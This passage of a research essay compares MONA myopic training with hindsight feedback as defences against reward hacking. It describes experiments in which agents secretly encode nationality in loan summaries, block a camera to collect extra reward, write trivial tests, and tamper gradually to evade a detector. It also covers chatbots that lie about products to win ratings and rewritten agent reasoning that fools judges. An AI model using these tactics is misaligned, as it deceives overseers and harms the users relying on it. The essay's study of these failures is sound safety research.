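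In five runs of each method, the MONA agent reached roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above it. Neither lost much reward for mentioning nationality in its summary. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same, so only the ordinary agent was using nationality.

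The ordinary agent conveyed the information through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the same teacher was English, it warned in its summary about an extremely low margin.

Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent didn't learn to use accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, since training still rewards the second step for doing so. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding, and said stronger optimisation might bring out the behaviour. He also thought accidental encoding was much more likely in this task, where the secret is a single bit, than in tasks where the agent has to hide more information.

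The third environment is Camera Dropbox, the gridworld that Heath later used. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so blocking the camera lets the agent collect the reward for both boxes.

Pushing a box towards the hole earns no reward until the box drops in, so a myopic agent needs approval to guide it. Farquhar and colleagues worked out a policy that does the task as intended, then set the approval for each position to the reward this policy would go on to earn from there. Lindner explained to Filan that blocking the camera earns no extra approval because the intended policy would never push in a second box, so it gains nothing from a blocked camera.

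With an optimisation horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. When training passed reward back over more steps, the agent started to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack takes fewer moves. In a variant where blocking the view takes more boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. A designer can't rely on this, because they won't usually know how many steps the hack takes.

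Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network policy. According to Heath, who checked the data they released, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack about as fast as a new agent learned the task. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

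A fourth environment gave no useful result and appears only in an appendix. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but always went back to bidding honestly, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

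In both language-model tasks, the ordinary agent hacked even though a judge that saw no outcomes scored its first step. These comparisons can't show whether a myopic agent needs such a judge.

### Letting a frozen model finish the task

Another experiment on the loan task does address this. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of a model, one that doesn't change during training, instead of asking a language model to rate it. The frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. They call this grounded approval. The agent still trained myopically, so no reward from its own second step reached its first.

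The hidden use of nationality came back, and the decisions changed when Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on the applications. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

Suppose an English applicant's income exceeds their expenses. The label is still "reject", because every English applicant has that label. A neutral summary will probably lead the frozen model to accept, so it scores −1. A slightly gloomier summary may lead the model to reject, which scores +1. Training therefore makes gloomy summaries of English applicants more common. The frozen model doesn't have to know any code, because any reader is more likely to turn down an applicant whose file sounds bad.

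Another analysis supports this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the reward from its decisions with the reward from the agent's own decisions. The gap was small early in training, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any copy of the model would read a summary. The gap grew later as the agent learned to decode its own hints better than the frozen model could. They call the early strategy a single-step hack and the later one a multi-step hack.

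Grounded approval turns the hack into a single-step one, which myopic training can't stop. The frozen model performs the second half, so the agent receives the whole reward for the first half. In the triangle example, the judge fitted to measured rewards has the same effect, through a score it learned from earlier episodes.

This is the most direct evidence for keeping outcomes out of approval, but it comes from a single two-step task with one bit to hide. The experiment put the frozen model's result directly into the approval, so it also didn't test the other way outcomes can reach a judge, which is fitting the judge to past results.

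The other judge in the comparison was also a weak stand-in for a foresight model, because it rated only mentions of nationality and hardly affected the results. The experiment shows that outcome-based approval can restore a hack in a myopic agent, but not that a judge with useful forecasts about the loan decision would have avoided it.

### The earlier proposal to decouple approval

Farquhar and colleagues note that grounded approval resembles an older idea, decoupled approval, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). That paper is about agents that interfere with the channel through which they receive feedback. If an agent receives feedback on an action only after taking it, the action may already have corrupted the feedback.

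One fix is for the agent to describe each action to a human, who scores it before the agent carries it out. That is slow, so Uesato and colleagues have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, asks for feedback on the other, the query $k$, and trains only on that feedback. Uesato and colleagues present their method as a version of Christiano's approval-directed agents, which could also receive feedback on an action they hadn't taken.

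They prove that this works under a strong assumption, which is that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query was. If the true approval is $\delta(s,k)$ and the state after the action, $s'$, adds a corruption $c_{s'}$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

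The last term can be split into a product because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, which makes the corruption independent of the query. The final factor is always zero, since raising the probability of some actions must lower that of others, so the corruption drops out on average. If the agent received feedback on the action it took, the corruption would depend on that action, and training would reinforce whichever actions produced the most corruption. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break the assumption.

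They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0 on the real task. A myopic agent trained on approval tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4. A myopic agent trained on decoupled approval tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also registered as tampering in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent probably gained nothing from tampering. The results are averages of only two runs.

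Most of the improvement came from myopic training on approval. The agent without decoupling collected apples normally and tampered only if it ran into the blocks on its way. It didn't go looking for them, which is what the MONA argument predicts.

Uesato and colleagues also tried using a tampering detector to penalise an ordinary agent. The detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. This experiment shows the same problem as the compressed ransomware example.

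Their judge did depend on outcomes, though, because its approval came from a value network trained on the task's true rewards. Those rewards were correct, so this did no harm. The same kind of network trained on the measured rewards in the triangle problem would give trivial tests a score of 0.95, whether the agent wrote them or only asked about them. Decoupling prevents an action from corrupting its own score, but it can't correct a judge that learned the wrong scores.

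### From pure forecasts to ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues list six kinds of approval, ranging from approval based only on forecasts to a full reconstruction of ordinary reinforcement learning. They claim that, in general and with perfect optimisation, approval that depends more on outcomes will lead to higher observed reward and less safety.

| Source of approval | What they expect | Evidence in the MONA paper |
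|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer forecasts whether the action would help them finish the task personally | One of the safest options and the most restrictive | None |
| 2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Quite safe, and often the right choice | No multi-step hacks in the test-writing and loan tasks |
| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Allows more strategies, but the predictor may foresee high reward from a hack and not report the hack | None |
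| 4. The overseer plays the task out and uses the resulting reward | Stops hacks the overseer wouldn't complete, but the agent may nudge them into completing one | The hidden use of nationality returned in the loan task |
| 5. The agent plays the task out in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but without hacks that rely on things the simulator lacks | None |
| 6. The overseer works the approval out from the real final reward | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning | Ordinary agents hacked in all three main environments |

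Farquhar and colleagues classify their main experiments as the second kind, but the camera task fits the fourth better, because its approval is the exact reward that a well-behaved policy would earn if it took over. On that reading, approval from played-out results was safe in the camera task because the well-behaved policy never completes the hack, and unsafe in the loan task because the frozen model completed it without anyone intending it to. A designer who uses the fourth kind needs to know how easily the agent can influence whoever finishes the task.

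The order of the kinds of approval in this range is supported mostly by argument. Only the loan task compares two kinds directly, the second and the fourth, and they came out in the predicted order. Farquhar and colleagues leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to future work.

They published the paper at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2025. In a March 2026 follow-up, Heath set out to test the range in the camera task. He reran the simplest version of the original experiment, which doesn't use a neural network, but took the neural network results from the released data instead of retraining those agents. His small trials with learned approval were too short to rank the options, and he left the fourth and fifth kinds for later.

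Myopic training on approval is already common in a simpler form. Lindner told Filan that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback is more or less MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. But Farquhar and colleagues don't yet recommend MONA for agents that work on a task for many steps. They think developers can still catch and patch most reward hacks in current systems, and they would increase monitoring first. Lindner would like to see someone try to build the best possible agent for a realistic task and compare different kinds of approval.

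## The case for judging in hindsight

Even if the judge never sees outcomes, the agent can still gain by deceiving the overseer into a better opinion of its current action. The overseer forecasts the outcome after reading what the agent wrote, so the agent can raise the forecast by writing something more hopeful. Training then rewards it for encouraging high expectations, whether or not they are met. Someone who rates the action after seeing the result is harder to fool, because they can compare what they got with what the agent promised.

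In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally and test it. They criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots, in which people rate a response soon after reading it. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the response. The final version appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

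### Two ways to value the same advice

In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option C has 8K and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, and its listing doesn't give a resolution. Only the chatbot can see the listings. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer chose B.

Liang and colleagues describe the end of such a conversation with two variables. One is the state of the world $s$, which includes what each television can do, and the other is the customer's state of mind $z$, which includes their beliefs. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility this customer can expect in that world. A customer who rates the chatbot immediately has to guess $s$, so the value they report is

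$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what they believe about the world. In hindsight, the facts come from a world model $P^W$, which simulates what happens:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

In the first formula, $z$ determines both what the customer buys and what they think they are buying, so a lie changes both. In the second, a lie still changes what they buy, but it can't change what the television can do.

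The utility score in their experiments is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. If B turns out not to have 8K, a customer who believed the chatbot expects a score of 1 but gets −1. An honest recommendation of C scores 1 in both foresight and hindsight. Foresight therefore rates the lie as highly as the honest recommendation, and B's lower price may make the lie rate higher.

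### Why simulated outcomes might be enough

Real outcomes take time, and letting customers make bad purchases just to collect training data would be wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the customer's decision and its result. They argue that this works even if the chatbot's own model does the simulating, because the simulator can fill in the facts without reading the conversation. Its mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot said. If it wrongly assumes that B has 8K, the chatbot will learn to recommend B, but it can't learn to cause the mistake.

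A theorem in their appendix covers how much of the future the rater needs to see. It assumes that the rater picks between two results by a logistic rule, like the one used earlier to fit preferences. If the rater sees $N$ steps ahead, the difference in return that drives their choice is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps and about 0.05 with 50. The theorem takes what the rater sees as true, so it doesn't support the claim about simulated outcomes, which rests only on the simulator's independence from the conversation.

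### Three advice tasks

The experiments cover an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each task has ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and each conversation is about three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature can be listed as present, absent or unspecified. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, simulates the outcome and compares the service from two chatbots. It makes the comparison either right after the conversations or after partial hindsight, which reveals whether the item it bought meets the requirement.

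Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per task. One training method, DPO, adjusts the chatbot directly on recorded comparisons. The other, PPO, first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the chatbot on that model's scores. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1:

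| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Leaving the shop without buying anything scores 0, so the chatbots trained on immediate feedback left customers worse off than buying nothing would have, and those trained with hindsight left them only slightly better off. The smaller simulator was less accurate but still removed most of the gap, as expected from the independence argument. In the other two tasks, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while utility fell, and training with hindsight raised utility.

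The PPO run with immediate feedback is especially relevant to foresight models because its reward model was the kind of trained, outcome-free judge that the MONA experiments lacked. The reward model learned from raters who had seen no outcomes, and it scored conversations without information about their outcomes. The run produced the worst result in the table. However, the raters were asked which service they found more satisfactory, and they might have been more careful if asked how much the advice would help.

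Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, who chatted with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants had an assigned requirement and picked their questions from a short menu. They rated the service out of 5, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the result | True utility | Buyers' regret rate |
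|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Nobody actually bought anything, so the regret figures are only a rough guide. But the first ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that helped people and one that harmed them, so even a foresight model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have scored the two almost equally.

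Training with partial hindsight can still teach an agent to mislead about things the outcome doesn't reveal, as Liang and colleagues show in a failure case. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain, and they never found out that the cheaper model had them too. By the paper's measure, their utility was 770/950, or about 0.81.

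### Persuading people and models

The same problem appeared earlier with human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. They approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs than before training, but correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

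In the programming task, people's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points, even though they could run their own tests. The training reward also depended on a kind of outcome, whether the program passed the two simplest available tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. Seeing a result doesn't help much if the agent can make the visible part look good.

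Language models have the same weakness as judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured something close to this on medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers against a checklist during training, and three stronger models checked its scores afterwards. At each checkpoint they looked at the checklist items for which the weak judge had just started giving credit. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in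 medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Each answer was a single action, so these were single-step hacks.

### Kokotajlo's objection and Shah's reply

In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem for an agent that operates a computer. He imagined a training run with a trillion small actions, in which three models would use 10,000 tokens to debate whether each action was a good idea, without seeing its outcome. He expected the agent to learn actions that "look good to the judges but aren't actually useful" for real tasks.

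Shah replied that this agent sounded weaker than a human, so he wasn't sure why it would hack the judge. He added that the overseer sees the history of the episode and can correct course. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link when the agent is booking a restaurant table, but should then approve going back and not repeat the mistake straight away. Shah expected a somewhat inefficient agent that sometimes clicks the wrong link but still gets things done. He took no position on whether it would do as well as an agent trained on outcomes.

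Kokotajlo also asked why companies weren't already doing this if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about companies in public, but said he could suggest improvements to any AI lab. He added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers had little reason to accept the lower observed reward that comes with MONA.

Some evidence suggests that weak agents don't find a judge's flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using judges that sometimes accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer. The untrained model almost never wrote anything like this (19 of 174,760 responses), and it didn't learn to within 300 training steps. When the researchers put two such tricks into 3% to 3.8% of its fine-tuning examples, it exploited one of them in all six runs, so the judge had been protected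 by how rarely the model tried the tricks.

That protection is weaker against persuasion, because a language model learns to sound confident and reassuring from ordinary text. Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found misleading behaviour that nobody had planted, in models far weaker than a person. Shah's first reply holds for odd tricks that the agent is unlikely to stumble on, but not for an agent that writes to its judge about things the judge can't check. Agents have also become stronger since 2025, and the ones that Wijk and colleagues studied in July 2026 worked together to fool a scorer.

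The second reply assumes that an overseer who sees the history will believe it over the agent's own account. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 recordings of web agents. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but left every action and screenshot unchanged, then showed the whole record to nine language-model judges. In one case, the agent had selected 31 March instead of 30 March. When the researchers rewrote its reasoning to say that the system had confirmed the correct date, the judge changed its verdict from failure to success. Invented progress of this kind raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o judged successful by 27 percentage points. With a warning in the prompt, the increase was still 18 points.

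The researchers wrote the false reasoning in these tests, so the tests don't show that an agent would learn to write it. The tests also count against judging both with and without outcomes, since the judges believed the agent even after seeing the finished task. The raters in RLHS also read the conversation along with the outcome. A developer could remove the agent's commentary from what either kind of judge sees, but a judge without outcomes would then lose the agent's explanation of what an unfamiliar step is for.

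### The answer from the MONA side

Responding to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues classify the chatbot's behaviour as sycophancy, a single-step hack that MONA doesn't prevent. They would address it through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided, without showing the judge any outcomes. Using hindsight instead would bring back multi-step hacks, as grounded approval did in the loan task. They think forecasts combined with better oversight of single steps will be safer for future superhuman models.

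In his reply to Kokotajlo, Biddulph said he thought it was clearly easier to fool a person about the end result of a task that takes weeks than about one step of it. As tasks get longer, more of what the rater sees in hindsight is the agent's own work.

Better oversight of single steps has so far been only a partial solution, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton found with the critic in their maths experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a much stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and the panel's rejection rate for newly credited items stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors. But the stronger judge didn't help with flaws that the checklist failed to mention. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original and thought the trained one was less accurate and less concise.

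The claim that single-step hacks usually do less harm is more convincing for an agent that clicks through web pages than for an adviser, whose single answer may be all the user gets before deciding.

### What separates an adviser from an agent

The independence argument works in the shop example because the chatbot can't change the televisions, so the simulator can ignore the conversation and still know which ones have 8K. An agent that acts changes the facts being simulated. To simulate what follows from ten easy tests, the simulator has to see the tests, and the agent can influence the simulated result through what it puts in them. The simulated outcome then loses the independence from the agent that was supposed to make it safe.

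The settings also differ in how they score the result. In both the shop and the loan experiment with grounded approval, one model writes a text, another makes a decision based on it, and the result of the decision determines the reward for the text. Hindsight made the chatbot more honest in the shop, where purchases were scored against a correct list of features. It made the loan agent use nationality in a task where decisions were scored against labels that tracked nationality. Hindsight helps if the outcome measure is right and the agent can't tamper with it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly for cases where outcome measures are imperfect, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

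RLHS also doesn't test a better-informed forecaster. The customer who gives the immediate rating can't see the listings, but an overseer who had them could catch a false claim about a television as soon as the chatbot made it. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, makes a general argument for using outcomes, which is that a judge that rereads what the predictor saw can repeat its own biases, while an outcome adds new evidence. The listings would also add new evidence, though they aren't an outcome. Hindsight has a real advantage when nobody can check a promise in advance, such as a promise that the customer will enjoy the restaurant.

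### An experiment with both kinds of hack

A fair comparison of the judges needs a single environment where the agent can both mislead its judge and set up a later cheat. The closest existing comparison measures only task success. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) continued training a small model on simulated household tasks in two versions. One calculated the credit for each step using the final result and the next observation, and the other replaced that information with fixed placeholder text. Both versions initially solved 77 of 128 test tasks. After three updates, the version with hindsight solved 72 and the other 70, and after six updates the numbers were reversed. Zhang calls the result unresolved. In the hindsight version, only 7 of 96 groups of attempts had any variation in reward, so there was very little to learn from.

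The test-writing task from the MONA paper would need only one addition: in step one, the agent would also write the overseer a short note on what the tests cover. A false note would be a single-step hack, and easy tests would set up the two-step hack. Every agent would start from the same model and train myopically, with the same judge model scoring step one. Only the information shown to the judge would differ. The last two columns give the results expected from the arguments above.

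| What the judge sees in step one | False notes | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests and the note | Common | Rare, unless a note makes them sound thorough |
| The same, plus an independent list of the cases the tests cover | Rare | Rare |
| The tests and the note, plus how many of the agent's own tests its program later passed | Common, since a high pass rate seems to confirm the note | Common |
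| The tests and the note, plus how the program later did on thorough hidden tests | Rare | Rare |

The second judge is an informed forecaster, which RLHS didn't include. The fourth has a perfect measure of the outcome. A real developer wouldn't have one, but comparing the fourth judge with the third would show whether any failure of the third comes from hindsight itself or from a faulty measure. Repeating all four without the note would show how much the results depend on the agent being able to talk to its judge. Heath has already written code for swapping different kinds of approval in and out of the camera task, but that task wouldn't work here because its agent only pushes boxes and can't tell its judge anything.

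A stronger judge with more time could rescore step one at regular intervals to detect false notes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and checks whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows, because a fixed bias in either judge would only shift the gap by a constant amount. The researchers could detect easy tests by comparing the program's results on its own tests and the hidden ones.

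The researchers would also have to make sure that the agent tries both hacks. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model produced each trick before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest product. If the product is tiny for false notes, the researchers could infer nothing about the judge from their absence, and should add a few examples of them to every agent's fine-tuning data. They should also choose hard problems, since Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy ones. Their runs would have to be much longer than Zhang's, since the two-step hack took hundreds of training steps to appear in the MONA experiments.

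The most informative comparison would be between the second judge and the third. If the informed forecaster's agent writes honest notes and better programs, the MONA paper is right that single-step oversight can deal with overly optimistic forecasts. If that agent still learns to mislead the forecaster, and the agent judged on its own test results writes programs that do better on the hidden tests, even flawed hindsight is worth having in a task like this.

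## The case for letting in a limited amount of outcome information

Showing outcomes to a judge is dangerous because the judge may learn from a successful cheat. Some outcome information may avoid this problem because there is too little of it to teach the judge that lesson, it arrives before the cheat has succeeded, or it comes only from cases that someone has checked. At least six designs try to use outcomes in one of these ways. Most are still proposals, supported more by argument and arithmetic than by experiments.

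| Design | What gets through | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Test finished judges | A choice among the candidates | The developer |
| Recalibrate the scores | The shape of one rising curve | The judge's output |
| Teach the overseer from past cases | Whatever the overseer learns from them | The overseer |
| Show the next state | The result of a single step | The overseer and the judge |
| Lengthen the agent's horizon | Rewards from the next few steps | The agent's update |
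| Train the judge on outcomes a little | Final results, at a low weight | The judge's parameters |

The table is ordered roughly from the designs that make it hardest for a hack's payoff to reach training to those that make it easiest. Counting bits of information helps only with the top of the table. A screenshot contains far more bits than a choice among sixteen judges, but it shows one step of an episode, and the payoff from a multi-step hack usually comes later.

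Several of these designs need audited outcomes, meaning results checked by a method the agent couldn't influence. In the programming task, a program's score on hidden tests counts, but its score on the agent's own tests doesn't.

### Testing finished judges

Suppose a developer trains $k$ judges on forecasts alone, using different raters or random seeds, then compares their scores with audited outcomes and keeps the best judge. The outcomes affect only the choice of judge, so by the earlier count they pass on at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 3 bits for eight judges and about 10 for a thousand.

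Limiting the bits of outcome information also limits the probability of ending up with a bad judge. Let $p$ be the probability that training on forecasts alone produces a judge that favours a particular hack. Selection can't create this preference, so the developer can only pick such a judge if at least one of the $k$ candidates already has it, which has probability at most $kp$. With $p$ at 1% and sixteen candidates, the bound is 16%. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and therefore the bound, and with a thousand candidates the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

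The test used to choose a judge matters more than the number of bits. If one of the sixteen judges favors easy tests, the developer will probably keep it when selecting for the agent with the highest measured reward, but probably not when scoring the agents' programs on hidden tests.

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, that even an imperfect test is much more useful for rejecting models than for training them. In his example, 90% of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals the developer doesn't want. A test passes 90% of the aligned AIs and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the developer throws away every AI that fails and tries another idea, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs pass out of every 100, so a passing AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer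 instead trains the AI to pass the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because a small change is enough to get a misaligned AI past the test and training will probably find it.

The same arithmetic, with the same limits, applies to testing whether judges favour hacks. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the chance that an AI is aligned to just 2%. A commenter added that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Sixteen judges fitted to the same raters' forecasts would share those raters' blind spots, so the test would find little difference between them.

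A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that holding a test back is always better. The calculation has two parts:

$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1/9 and the test multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test usually lowers that multiplier, but it may also raise the odds before the test, sometimes by more. Only 18% of the AIs in the example pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average, and a developer who can make only one gains little from the test. The reply recommends using a good test to learn which training ideas to abandon, rather than retrying until something passes. This is also good advice for judges, because fitting another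 judge takes fairly little compute, but training an agent against each candidate to see what happens may take a lot.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a practical example of this kind of selection. The judges were language models that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The researchers used a held-out set of examples to choose prompts and to set a threshold for each judge in each environment, because the judges tended to use different parts of the scale. This scale allows only twelve thresholds, from flagging everything to flagging nothing. Choosing one of four judges and one of twelve thresholds would let in at most $\log_2 48$, or about 5.6 bits, before counting the choice of prompt. The researchers also measured the judges' accuracy on the same set, so the reported accuracy is probably a little too high. A developer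 who wants an unbiased estimate needs a second audited set that was not used to make these choices.

### Recalibrating the scores

A judge may rank actions correctly but use the wrong scale, for instance because its raters avoided extreme numbers. The developer can compare a sample of the judge's scores with audited outcomes and fit one curve that converts every old score into a corrected one. The curve can be a sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shape with two adjustable numbers, or it can come from isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that can have many steps but never goes down. Heath tried both on the camera task.

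If approval is the whole reward, applying a rising curve $g$ to it doesn't change which action is best, because $f(s,a) > f(s,a')$ implies $g(f(s,a)) > g(f(s,a'))$, although a staircase-shaped curve can turn a small difference into a tie. The curve changes the size of the gaps between actions, and so the speed of training, but it can't rank a setup action above one that the overseer preferred.

This stops being true when training adds an immediate reward. One example has two actions and the curve $g(x) = 0.5 + 3(x - 0.5)$, which stretches scores away from 0.5.

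| Action | Immediate reward | Forecast | Total before | Recalibrated forecast | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

B's forecast was already higher than A's, but the curve gives B the higher total too. It widens the gap between the forecasts from 0.05 to 0.15, which is more than A's 0.10 advantage in immediate reward. Any curve with an average slope above 2 between those forecasts would also give B the higher total.

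The new ranking may be correct. If actions forecast at 0.55 turn out to be worth 0.65 on average, the old scale undervalued B. But the curve stretches every score in that range by the same factor, including those of actions the overseer overrated because the agent explained them persuasively. A steep curve therefore increases what an agent can gain by impressing the overseer, relative to the immediate reward.

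Fitting the curve to measured rewards would be much worse. In the earlier programming example, the overseer gave trivial tests 0.35 and thorough tests 0.65, but the measured rewards were 0.95 and 0.70, and the agent wrote trivial tests 10% of the time. A staircase can't go down as the overseer's score rises, so the best fit gives both kinds the same score, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.725, and the judge no longer scores thorough tests higher. An ordinary sigmoid can slope downwards, and here the best fit does, which ranks trivial tests above thorough ones.

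A developer should therefore allow only curves that rise. If the unrestricted fit slopes downwards, either the overseer's forecasts or the outcome measure must be badly wrong, and the developer should find out which before training.

### Teaching the overseer from past cases

A curve can't help if the overseer ranks actions wrongly. One remedy is to let the overseer study cases from completed episodes before making new forecasts. Each case contains an action, the forecast made at the time and the audited outcome.

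Suppose an overseer doesn't pay attention to test coverage. They look at ten old cases in which the agent wrote narrow tests, and in eight of them the program failed most of the hidden tests. From then on, they will give lower forecasts when the agent writes narrow tests. The judge never sees the old cases, but it learns from their outcomes indirectly through the overseer's forecasts. The cases also show the overseer what the agent can and can't do.

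Showing the overseer only a few cases does not limit how much the outcomes affect the labels, because the overseer may take a general rule from ten cases and apply it to thousands of labels. The protection comes from the audit. If the overseer saw the measured rewards from those ten cases instead of the audit results, they would learn that narrow tests lead to nearly perfect scores. An auditor who missed a hack would teach them the same false lesson, and the judge would learn to approve the setup action even though it was never shown an outcome.

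It probably helps to show the overseer how each result came about as well as the result itself. David Lindner made a related point to Filan about simulated futures, saying that a person who sees the whole path to a good result will be more sceptical than one who only scores the end. The overseer could also write down a reason whenever a past case changes their forecast. "Narrow tests miss bugs" is a good reason. If their only reason is that similar actions tend to score well, the developer should leave that forecast out of the training data, because the overseer is just passing on the reward.

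### Showing the overseer the next state

In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah advised letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the page that loads after a click. The judge should then see that page too, since otherwise it would have to guess what its raters saw there.

Farquhar and colleagues' causal diagram already has an arrow from the state just after an action to the approval for that action, so letting the overseer see that state gives the agent no new kind of incentive. Letting the overseer see the next state as well would create one, because it would add an arrow from a later state to the approval.

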